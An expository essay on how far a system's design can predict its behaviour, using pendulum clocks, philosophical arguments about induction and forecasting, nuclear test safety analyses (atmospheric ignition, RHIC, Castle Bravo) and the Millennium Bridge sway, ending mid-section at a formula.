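# How far a design can predict the behaviour of a new system

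## What it means to predict a system from its design

Predicting a system from its design means working out how a machine, a structure or a program will behave from the description its builders follow, before anyone has watched it in use. This description, called the design specification, covers the parts, how they connect, and what the whole should do. For a system that learns from data, the specification consists of its architecture, its training data, its training objective and any written statement of intended behaviour. The other main source of evidence is a track record, which consists of observations of how the system, or very similar ones, behaved in use. A new kind of system has a specification but no track record. Physicists were in this position before the first nuclear test, as are engineers before a new spacecraft's first flight and software companies when they release a new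 language model, a program that continues text and forms the basis of chatbots. How much they can learn from the specification alone depends on what else they know, as the simple example of a pendulum clock shows.

### A pendulum clock

A pendulum clock keeps time by the swing of a weighted rod. Falling weights or a spring drive a train of gears, and a catch called the escapement lets the gears advance one step at a time, in rhythm with the pendulum. Anyone with drawings that give the length of the rod and the number of teeth on each wheel can calculate how fast the hands will turn. For small swings, the time T of one full swing, there and back, is

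T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length of the pendulum and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A length of 0.99 metres gives a swing of almost exactly two seconds, or about 0.501 swings a second. Peña Ramirez, Olvera and colleagues (2016), in *The sympathy of two pendulum clocks*, worked with two large clocks whose rods have that length, and measured 0.5003 swings a second for a clock running alone.

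The drawings do not contain g, however, because g depends on where the clock stands. In 1672, the French astronomer Jean Richer's clock lost 2 minutes 28 seconds a day at Cayenne, about five degrees north of the equator, according to the passage of Isaac Newton's *Principia* that appears in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Richer, Jean* (2008). Because T varies with the inverse square root of g, a loss of that size corresponds to gravity about a third of one per cent weaker than in Paris. Miguel Ohnesorge's *How Newton Derived the Shape of Earth* (American Physical Society, 2022) recounts that the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens had recently developed a theory of centrifugal motion that could explain the difference, since the Earth's rotation offsets gravity most at the equator. The clock was working properly but in a novel setting, meaning conditions that differed from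 those in which people had tested it.

The drawings also omit the people who look after the clock. Two years before Cayenne, Richer had taken two marine pendulum clocks to sea, and a severe storm stopped both. Huygens, the inventor of the pendulum clock, blamed Richer for neglecting to oil them and for not restarting the one that stopped first. Richer sent Huygens his own explanation, but the letter has not survived, so it is hard to tell whether the fault lay in the clocks or in how Richer looked after them.

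People discovered some of the clock's behaviour only by using it. In 1665 Huygens noticed that two of his clocks, hanging from one wooden beam, had synchronised after about half an hour, with their pendulums swinging in opposite directions. According to *Huygens’ clocks revisited*, he first suspected air currents and concluded only after further experiments that the beam was passing small movements from one clock to the other. Peña Ramirez and colleagues set up their own two clocks, as nearly identical as the factory could make them, on a shared wooden table. After about 30 minutes the pendulums were swinging together in the same direction, and both clocks had slowed to 0.4935 swings a second, so they lost roughly 19 minutes a day. More than 100 repetitions gave the same result.

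The team could then explain the effect with a model of the table and clocks that used only established laws of mechanics. Their earlier theoretical work had shown that whether such a pair runs fast or slow depends on the stiffness of the support. So the laws were enough once somebody knew to include the table in the calculation. Huygens lacked the mathematics for the problem in 1665, but he also had no reason to consider the beam until he saw the effect.

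### Prediction with no experience, from laws, and from a track record

People sometimes say that nobody can know what a new system will do until somebody tries it, but they can say this about very different states of knowledge. The forecaster may have no relevant experience, may know laws that others have tested on different objects, or may have the track record of the same kind of system.

The classic argument that reason cannot predict effects without experience comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, section IV of his *Enquiry* (1748), Hume imagines Adam at the moment of his creation, with perfect powers of reason and no past. Adam could see that water was clear and flowed, but could not have worked out from this that he might drown in it. Nor could he have told from a fire's glow and heat that touching it would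 burn him. Hume argues that a cause and its effect are distinct events, so examining the cause alone does not reveal the effect. When one billiard ball rolls towards another, we can imagine without contradiction that both will stop dead or that the first will bounce straight back, and reason alone gives no ground for preferring one outcome. Hume adds that people readily admit they know an effect by experience when it depends on "intricate machinery or secret structure of parts".

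Hume's argument rules out prediction without any experience, but not prediction from tested laws. A few paragraphs later, he describes how people use such laws to predict a new machine. Experience teaches them a law of motion, in his example the law that the force of a moving body depends on its mass and velocity. Geometry then helps an engineer apply the law by giving the right dimensions for the parts of "any species of machine". Unlike Adam, who has no laws at all, the engineer has a law learned from experience, though not from experience of that machine.

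Hume also argued that no reasoning can prove that the future will resemble the past. This gives no reason to prefer track records to laws of mechanics, because relying on either requires assuming that it will. Someone who trusts a clock because a hundred like it have kept good time is assuming that this one will too.

The English philosopher C. D. Broad argued in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925) that a man who has never seen a clock can predict how one must behave, if he knows its construction and has learnt the general rules about motion, springs and rigid bodies from other things. The prediction requires knowing how each part behaves separately and also a law for how those behaviours combine, and neither follows from the other. For example, a tank filled by two taps may fill more slowly than the sum of their separately measured flows, because the taps share a pipe. Predictions about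 clocks succeed because of what Broad called a "suppressed premise": people have already examined many other mechanical assemblies, found a simple rule for combining forces, and verified it on structures of very different kinds.

Without such a rule, a list of parts is not much help. Broad's example was silver chloride. Chemists in 1925 could not deduce its properties from those of silver and chlorine, or even from those of other compounds of silver and of chlorine, and had to study samples of it. Broad rightly qualified this with "so far as we know", because quantum mechanics now allows chemists to calculate many properties of compounds. Whether anyone can predict a whole from its parts therefore depends partly on the state of science at the time.

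Neural networks, the learned programs behind language models, are at present more like silver chloride than the clock. Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, but researchers can predict rather little about it from theory. The regularities they have found hold mostly in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity describes both falling objects on Earth and the Moon's orbit.

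### Inner and outer environment

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the American social scientist Herbert Simon (1996) described any artifact as a meeting point between an inner environment, the substance and organisation of the thing itself, and an outer environment, the surroundings in which it operates. Richer's clock had the same gears in Paris and in Cayenne, so only its outer environment changed. Whether an artifact serves its purpose depends on the fit between the two environments. A sundial, for example, is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston and useless in the Arctic winter. A design specification describes the inner environment in detail, but it covers the outer one, at best, as a set of assumptions.

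A good designer makes a system less dependent on its surroundings by insulating its inner parts. A ship's chronometer keeps a steady rate even when the ship pitches, so its maker needs only a few facts about the sea. This separation also makes prediction easier. If a system suits its purpose, an observer can often predict its behaviour from its purpose and surroundings while knowing little about its inside. For example, a weight-driven clock and a battery-driven clock show the same time. Even an observer who looks inside needs only a coarse description of the level below. Simon remarks that, luckily, the safety of bridges does not depend on having the right theory of elementary particles.

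The same property makes mild tests less informative than they look. In Simon's account, a bridge under ordinary traffic behaves simply as a level surface, and only an overload reveals the physical properties of its materials. A long record of light use therefore provides little information about where the limits are.

Simon also held that designers had to build some systems and watch them in order to understand them. Designers often know the laws of every component and still struggle to predict how the whole will behave, because it is hard to work out what even correct premises imply. Computer simulation helps with this, as in his example of weather forecasting. His stronger example of the need to build is time-sharing, in which one large computer serves many users at once. Its designers had only fragments of theory about how a design would handle users' competing demands. Most early designs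 had serious deficiencies, and most forecasts of their performance were badly wrong. Engineers made progress by building the systems, observing them and modifying them in stages.

Simon wrote that theory might have made the experiments unnecessary but did not, and that he knew of no expert with a specific idea of how it could have. This claim describes what people knew at the time, and it is weaker than the mathematical results that limit what anyone can predict about programs in general.

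### Inside view, outside view and reference class

In forecasting, an inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case itself, such as a system's design. An outside view is a forecast based on the record of how similar past cases turned out, and the reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster counts as similar. These are the senses that apply to designs, but EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* lists several other uses of "inside view" and "outside view", such as contrasting one person's private reasoning with a judgement that takes other people's opinions into account, and notes that some writers would rather drop both terms.

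The standard illustration is a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told about himself in *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of steady progress, the members estimated how long the rest would take. One of them, Seymour Fox, was an expert in curriculum development, and his estimate was close to everyone else's. Kahneman then asked him how comparable teams had fared. Collins's *The outside view* quotes a version in which Fox replied that about 40 per cent had never finished, that the others had needed seven to ten years, and that this team was slightly below average. The textbook took eight years and nobody ever used it. An earlier telling, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's planning anecdote*, puts the chance of failure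 at 50 per cent. Fox's figures came from memory, but they were still far more accurate than the team's estimate.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that this inside view makes their forecasts too optimistic. The remedy is to forecast from the outcomes of similar past cases, but Kahneman cautioned that the forecaster must choose the reference class properly.

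New technology makes that condition hard to meet. Imagine a forecaster in 1671 who takes an outside view of the clock bound for Cayenne. The natural reference class is well-made pendulum clocks in Paris, whose good record would have supported a forecast of good timekeeping. But those clocks all stood at the same latitude, so their record contained no sign that latitude mattered. Hume worried about this kind of inference, from familiar objects to others that "may be only in appearance similar". The forecaster could widen the class to all instruments on their first tropical voyage, but the added cases would be less like the clock. The choice of class rarely matters much for a familiar technology, because there are plenty of close cases. Since a new technology has none, the forecaster has to decide which features make a past case relevant, which takes some understanding of how the technology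 works. Forecasters disagree about when a rough reference class should outweigh a detailed argument.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A forecaster can also take an outside view of the prediction itself, by asking how often careful arguments of that kind turn out to contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this question to safety reports that put the chance of a catastrophe extremely low. Let X mean "the catastrophe occurs" and A mean "the argument is sound". The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability that a decision maker needs is

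P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose the report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that an argument of this quality has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.999 × 0.000000001, or just under one in a billion, to the total probability. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

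The result is only as reliable as the two added numbers. For the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Biomedical papers are only loosely comparable to engineering safety reports, but the estimate suggests that one in a thousand is not unreasonably high. There is no comparable evidence for the chance of disaster given a flawed argument, and the result is very sensitive to that number. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be about two in a billion, only double the report's figure.

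Extra uncertainty could lower a middling probability as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall. The correction matters little for ordinary risks, where it might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent. Ord and colleagues accept that some doubt always remains, because any supporting argument might also be flawed. An independent second argument still reduces the doubt, since both would have to fail together. They also apply the test to their own paper and find that even with a 90 per cent chance that their method is mistaken, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

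A real example is the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. An influential analysis put the risk that the machine would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis needed about 30 steps, and a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give it about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The analysis treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however dangerous the universe was. Their corrected bound was even lower, below one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument leaves the danger unknown, and the danger may turn out to be small.

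Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail. In a theory error, the general laws are wrong. In a model error, the laws are right but the description of the particular system is incomplete or wrong. In a calculation error, the arithmetic or the code is wrong. The chance that the argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculation is correct. They say "adequate" because a false theory can be good enough for the job. Newton's mechanics, for example, works for a clock even though it fails for the electrons in an atom.

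Their example of a theory error is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he derived from its temperature and the conduction of heat. Kelvin left out the heat from radioactive decay, which had not yet been discovered. A physicist who left it out today would be making a model error, so the type of error depends partly on the science of the day. For calculation error they cite the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one program supplied imperial units to another that required metric ones. Such slips are common even where lives depend on the answer. In hospitals, dosing mistakes affect roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the drugs that staff administer.

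Newton's treatment of Richer's clock is an example of model error. He modelled the Earth as a rotating fluid of uniform density and calculated that a pendulum keeping time in Paris would need shortening by 89 thousandths of an inch at Cayenne. The measured figure, according to APS, was 125 thousandths. The law of gravitation was adequate, but the Earth is denser towards its centre, a possibility Newton raised when he found that the two figures differed.

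Different kinds of error call for different checks. A second group that repeats the arithmetic will probably catch a confusion of units, but if it starts from the same drawing, it will not notice that the drawing omits the table under two clocks. To catch such omissions, Ord and colleagues recommend using models that other people have built independently and a team of critics assigned to argue that the danger is real. They also suggest testing the argument on smaller, more common accidents, where it predicts frequencies that can be compared with the record.

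## Two forecasts before nuclear tests: ignition of the atmosphere and the yield of Castle Bravo

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, concluded that the blast would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. Before the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, physicists there calculated how much energy the device would release, but it released about twice that amount or more. They needed an accurate number for the second forecast, whereas for the first they only had to show that one quantity was larger than another.

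### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The physicist Edward Teller suggested at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942 that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. Teller worried that the heat might also make light nuclei in the air join together, or fuse. Fusion releases energy too, so the reaction might heat the surrounding air and spread across the whole atmosphere. That summer J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, took the problem to Arthur Compton, the head of the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. Compton recalled that they had agreed on the need for further experiments. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the first bomb would produce too little heat and pressure for ignition, but nobody had measured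 how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Few details of the wartime calculations are public. The best-known version of the argument is report LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it remains unpublished, so it is unclear how closely the reasoning before the test matched the later version. The participants also remembered their confidence differently. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes a 1991 interview in which Bethe said the early calculations had found ignition "incredibly impossible". Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the conclusions about the test had depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.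 Teller had a motive to say this, because he wanted to build the hydrogen bomb.

### Energy gained and energy lost

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller reduced the problem to a comparison of two rates. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they all carry positive charge. They fuse only when they collide at very high speed, which requires a very high temperature. Each fusion can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the electronvolt being a unit of energy suited to single particles. The fragments share this energy with other nuclei through collisions, and some of it passes to the much lighter electrons. When nuclei deflect fast electrons, the electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the hot region. The reaction can sustain itself only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. The three physicists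 called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

If this ratio is above 1 at every temperature, a patch of hot air will cool down however hot it starts.

The rate of energy gain was the uncertain part. Without measurements, the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they had doubts. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they come close enough to touch, and that every fusion releases the full 17.7 MeV, although other outcomes release less. They also assumed that the fragments deposit their energy on the spot instead of spreading it through cooler air.

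Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, and fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). The physicists called this disquieting and gave two further reasons for confidence. First, the fragments travel some distance before they give up their energy, so the hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres to retain it. Heating that much air to such a temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Second, X-rays leaving so large a region would collide with hot electrons and take still more energy from them.

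The report nevertheless ends by allowing a "distant possibility" that some less simple mode of burning could sustain itself. It adds that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Exaggerating the inputs protected the conclusion against errors in their values, but it could still be wrong if the model left out a process.

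### Checks on the ignition argument

Bethe (1946) had already made the case in public, in the March issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He estimated that a bomb could heat the surrounding air or water to about one million degrees, compared with about 20 million degrees at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in the star, hydrogen nuclei would need several million years to use up the carbon, which is at least 10^14 times too slow for an explosion. A small volume of hot air or water would also lose its heat almost at once, unlike a star, which keeps burning because its radiation takes so long to escape.

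Bethe's enormous margin and the factor of 1.6 in LA-602 are compatible because they apply to different temperatures. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller searched all temperatures for the worst case and found it at roughly 100,000 times the temperature Bethe expected near a bomb.

Bethe trusted theory here because the nuclei in the heated air would collide at lower energies than physicists normally used in the laboratory. He thought that extrapolating to lower energies required only standard quantum mechanics, which had held in every such test with light nuclei, whereas extrapolating to higher energies was risky because new phenomena would certainly appear there. The main danger was a resonance, an energy at which a reaction becomes unusually likely. He found that even the strongest possible resonance left the reaction many powers of ten too weak.

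The stars also provided evidence of how the elements abundant in air and water had behaved at such temperatures. If those elements reacted readily, the stars, which contain them, would have consumed them or would shine more brightly. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, was not reassured, and in March 1946, before a planned underwater test, he wrote to Bethe that the bomb might start a fusion reaction in the sea. Bridgman worked on high pressures and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, so he did not dispute any particular number. He argued that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what happens far beyond known conditions, and that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He also feared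 that if scientists seemed careless, a public backlash might end their freedom to do research. Bethe's point about low energies answers part of this objection, since it implies that the explosion would not take the air or water far beyond known conditions, but it cannot rule out a process that nobody had thought of.

The experiments that LA-602 called for came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. For secrecy, the laboratory did not directly tell the experimenters what the data were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, and they had meant their guess to be too high rather than too low. By then the bombs had also changed. Hydrogen bombs released up to a thousand times as much energy as earlier bombs, and Bethe had warned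 that each improved bomb would need its own detailed assessment.

In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear of atmospheric ignition in the *Bulletin*, and the US government asked Lawrence Livermore, its second weapons laboratory, to check again. The laboratory's director reported the results in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). His staff assumed that nitrogen nuclei at high energies fuse five times as readily as was assumed in LA-602, and they set the other reaction rates at ten to a thousand times the measured values. They simulated a sudden release of 375 megatons in the air (one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the original energy. A simulated sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses more easily,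 also failed to burn.

In 1979 the Livermore physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a fuller analysis, which concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances. They calculated that an ocean with 20 times as much deuterium as the real one could ignite, but only if something released 20 million megatons of energy in it. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet device in 1961, released 50 megatons. From these figures a reader can see which facts the conclusion depends on and how far each would have to change.

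None of these analyses supports the best-known estimate of the risk. In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. Bethe told Dudley in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and when Kent asked him about Compton's figure through an intermediary in 2000, he suggested that Compton had made it up.

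That is a reasonable description of what the physics implies, but Ord and colleagues point out that even an argument for impossibility may contain a flaw. For ignition, that doubt is now very small, because the theory, the accelerator measurements and the evidence from stars would all have to be wrong in the same direction.

### Natural collisions as a track record for particle colliders

A similar question arose half a century later about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Its managers could draw on far more evidence from nature than the Los Alamos physicists had, because cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have been colliding with matter and each other for billions of years.

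In their safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory but used the record of natural collisions as a backup argument. One feared disaster was vacuum decay, in which a collision would tip empty space into a more stable state that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. The reviewers cited an estimate that about 10^47 comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected the Earth. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11. Since no natural collision had caused a disaster, they put the chance of RHIC causing one below 2 in 10^36.

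Another fear was that strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter, might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. The reviewers assessed this risk by looking at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield its surface. Fast iron nuclei hit iron there about 60 billion times a second, or some 10^28 times over the Moon's lifetime, and have not destroyed it.

Even a reference class of that size helps only if the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones. Kent (2000), playing devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for differences. RHIC collides gold with gold, and very heavy nuclei are rare both in cosmic rays and on the Moon. If only gold can make strangelets, the Moon's survival provides no useful limit on the risk. The strangelets' speeds could also differ. One made by a cosmic ray would enter the lunar rock at high speed and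 might break up, while two beams meeting head-on could leave one almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that assumptions of this kind could invalidate the limits, but considered them very implausible. Kent replied that a limit of one in a billion requires similar confidence in every assumption behind it.

The physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz tried to avoid the problem of speed by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Slow-moving strangelets from those collisions would eventually end up in new stars and make them explode, so the observed rate of stellar explosions limits how often strangelets can form. This is the argument, about 30 steps long, that produced the figure of two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues note that one doubtful step would be enough to undermine that figure, since a one in ten thousand chance of error is 50,000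 times as large.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) criticised the use of survival as evidence, which is a particular problem for the vacuum-decay limit of 2 in 10^36. Even if vacuum decay wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few remaining observers would still look back on a long and peaceful history, so the limit had much less support than such a small number suggested. The same reasoning applies to nuclear tests, since nobody could have survived to record that the atmosphere had caught fire. The Oak Ridge measurements do not have this weakness, because the experimenters would have been alive to report a high fusion rate.

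Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a limit that does not rely on the Earth's survival. If cosmic disasters were frequent, they reasoned, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they calculated that such disasters strike a given place less than once in a billion years. They then assumed that natural collisions are at least a thousand times as likely as RHIC to cause a disaster, which limits the risk from RHIC to one in a trillion per year.

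Kent's *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) soon showed that this correction was itself flawed, because most of the disasters in question, such as asteroid impacts, can destroy a planet only once it exists. If the danger begins at formation, early and late planets face the same risk over the same length of time, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence about that risk. Kent also doubted the factor of a thousand, since the most cautious assumptions in the RHIC review supported only a factor of ten.

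In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent, among others, for finding loopholes. They use the formation date mainly for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region of space whether or not a planet had formed there. For the other dangers, they point to neighbouring planets and very old stars, whose destruction people could have observed and survived. This answers the first objection better than the second, since they keep the factor of a thousand.

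Even a valid upper bound on risk is easy to misread as an estimate. Kent stresses that the cosmic-ray arguments give only an upper bound, and that the actual risk may be zero. A decision maker who has only the bound should ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were exactly that high. Over RHIC's planned ten years, a bound of two in a billion per year becomes two in a hundred million. For a population of six billion, a risk that high would mean 120 expected deaths.

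Dar and his colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but their bound would allow an almost certain catastrophe over that time. Jaffe and colleagues first described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. After Kent criticised such wording, they withdrew it and placed more weight on their theoretical arguments. According to Kent, the government had already authorised the collider, based partly on the original version of their paper.

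A later safety study, of microscopic black holes at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, arranged its arguments in a way that Ord and colleagues prefer. Its first argument was that any such black hole would quickly evaporate. If that was wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays would probably keep an electric charge and so stop inside the Earth, where they would already have done visible damage. If that was also wrong, the survival of very dense stars showed that the dangerous kinds do not exist. Each added argument covers the case in which the one before it fails, whereas each step in a chain of 30 is another place where the reasoning can fail. The protection is weaker if all the arguments depend on the same piece of physics.

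### The Castle Bravo forecast

Castle Bravo was the first explosion in a 1954 series of American hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific. On 1 March it released 15 megatons, and it remains the most powerful test the United States has carried out. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, describe the yield as roughly twice what was expected. Ord and colleagues give the prediction as 4 to 8 megatons, so the actual yield was about two to four times the forecast. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat so badly that one of the crew died, which caused an international incident.

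For Castle Bravo, the Los Alamos physicists had to forecast the yield, which was much harder than forecasting whether the air would burn. The ignition forecast required knowing only which of two rates was larger. Only a large error in favour of ignition could overturn the conclusion, and the doubtful inputs had already been pushed in that direction. A yield forecast is a single best figure, and an error in any important input shifts it up or down, so deliberately exaggerating an input only makes the forecast less accurate.

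An error the size of Bravo's would have made no practical difference to Bethe's factor of 10^14, but it could have cancelled the factor of 1.6 in LA-602 if it had affected the estimated energy gain at 10 MeV. That factor was therefore weak protection by itself. The conclusion was safe because the inputs were exaggerated and no bomb could heat enough air to anywhere near 10 MeV.

People who have to decide how far to keep ships and islanders from a test also need an upper limit on the yield more than a best estimate. A limit of four times the forecast would have covered Bravo's yield even with a forecast at the bottom of the reported range, but a higher limit requires a larger evacuation. The limit must also come from outside the forecasting model, because a model that omits a source of energy will produce an upper limit that is too low as well.

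### The disputed cause of the error

For decades, the usual explanation of Bravo's yield was such an omission. Natural lithium is a mixture of lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers had supposedly underestimated how much lithium-7 would contribute to the explosion. Ord and colleagues use this account as their main example of a model error. They say the laboratory understood the theory, but its model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

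Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, say that this explanation is false. When they recalculated the test with the laboratory's modern computer programs, they found that lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield. Because this contradicted internal Los Alamos documents as well as popular histories, they asked colleagues at Livermore to check it independently, and Livermore's own programs gave similar results. The article reports only the outcome of these calculations, so outside readers cannot examine the details. But the agreement between the two laboratories' separate programs is stronger evidence than a story that people had mostly repeated from one another.

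People believed the story because Los Alamos really had known too little about the lithium-7 reaction. Nobody had studied it in detail before the test, and the designers' calculations treated it crudely. One of the first papers to measure it came out on the day of the explosion, and by July the laboratory had raised its estimate of how often the reaction occurs by a factor of more than six. But the story lacked a calculation showing that this gap in knowledge was large enough to account for the megatons missing from the forecast.

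Bates and Chadwick speculate that the fault may have been in the equations describing how materials behave under extreme conditions. They concede that the real reason may never be known, and few documents from the time explain how the laboratory resolved the discrepancy. Bravo remains a clear example of experts getting a forecast wrong despite knowing that the stakes were high, but it is no longer clear that an overlooked reaction was the cause. The failure would still count as a model error if the equations for the materials were inadequate, but would be closer to a calculation error if the computer calculation was too crude.

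Each diagnosis leads to a different correction. Someone who blames a missing reaction will measure that reaction and search for others like it. Los Alamos did study lithium-7 more closely, and the measurements remain useful for research on fusion power. But they would not have corrected a mistake about materials, which could have made the next forecast wrong too.

A convincing explanation also gives people little reason to keep looking while witnesses and records are still available. The best protection is to test the explanation as soon as somebody proposes it, by adding the supposed cause to the model and checking whether the calculation matches what happened. Bates and Chadwick published the result of that test 70 years after the explosion. Researchers have also had to revise the first accepted explanation for the swaying of London's Millennium Bridge.

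## The London Millennium Bridge and the crowd its designers did not model

The London Millennium Bridge is a footbridge over the Thames between St Paul's Cathedral and the Tate Modern art gallery. It opened on 10 June 2000, swayed from side to side under its first crowds, and closed two days later. Its design met the codes of the time, which did not cover this kind of movement. People changed how they walked when the deck moved, and this made it move more. The designers had treated the crowd as a load that would not respond to the bridge.

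### Opening day

The engineering firm Arup designed the bridge with the architects Foster and Partners and the sculptor Anthony Caro. They wanted a very thin structure, so the suspension cables run beside the deck and rise only 2.3 metres over the 144-metre centre span, which has a shorter span on either side. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an article in Ingenia by two Arup engineers, reports that up to 100,000 people crossed on the first day, with as many as 2,000 on the bridge at once. The peak density was about 1.3 to 1.5 people per square metre.

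The sway built up when many people were walking and died down when they stopped or the crowd thinned. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005) gives the largest movements as about 70 millimetres on the centre span and 50 on the south span. When the sway became large enough, people had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades, which stopped it from growing further. The vertical movements stayed within the range the designers had predicted.

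On the day the bridge closed, Bridge Design & Engineering's *Millennium Bridge to close after only two days* (2000) mentioned both high winds and the size of the crowd. The same magazine's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) reported that by 28 June, Arup's Tony Fitzpatrick was blaming the way people had walked.

### How walkers drive the sway

A person walking at two steps a second pushes the ground alternately left and right, so the sideways push repeats once a second. It is only about a tenth as strong as the downward push. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers before 2000 paid little attention to the sideways push, assuming that its effect would be negligible in a crowd walking out of step.

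That assumption fails once the deck moves. A few people may happen to step together and start a slight sway. Everyone on the deck then makes small adjustments to keep their balance. On average, these adjustments push the deck in the direction it is already moving, which adds energy to the sway. A larger sway leads to larger adjustments, which add still more energy. Arup's engineers believed that people added this energy mainly by falling into step with the deck, because that was more comfortable, and they named the effect synchronous lateral excitation.

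To measure the force, Arup arranged for people to walk on moving platforms in two university laboratories, and from July 2000 it ran crowd tests on the bridge itself. The average sideways force per walker turned out to be proportional to the sideways velocity of the deck:

F = kV

Here F is the force, V is the velocity and k is a constant. Friction and other losses drain energy from a bridge's sway. This damping also produces a force proportional to velocity, but in the opposite direction, so each walker cancels a fixed amount of it.

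### The critical number of walkers

Arup's formula for the number of walkers that cancels all of the damping comes from Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*. Two of the firm's engineers, Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, later wrote it as

N = 4πcfM / μk

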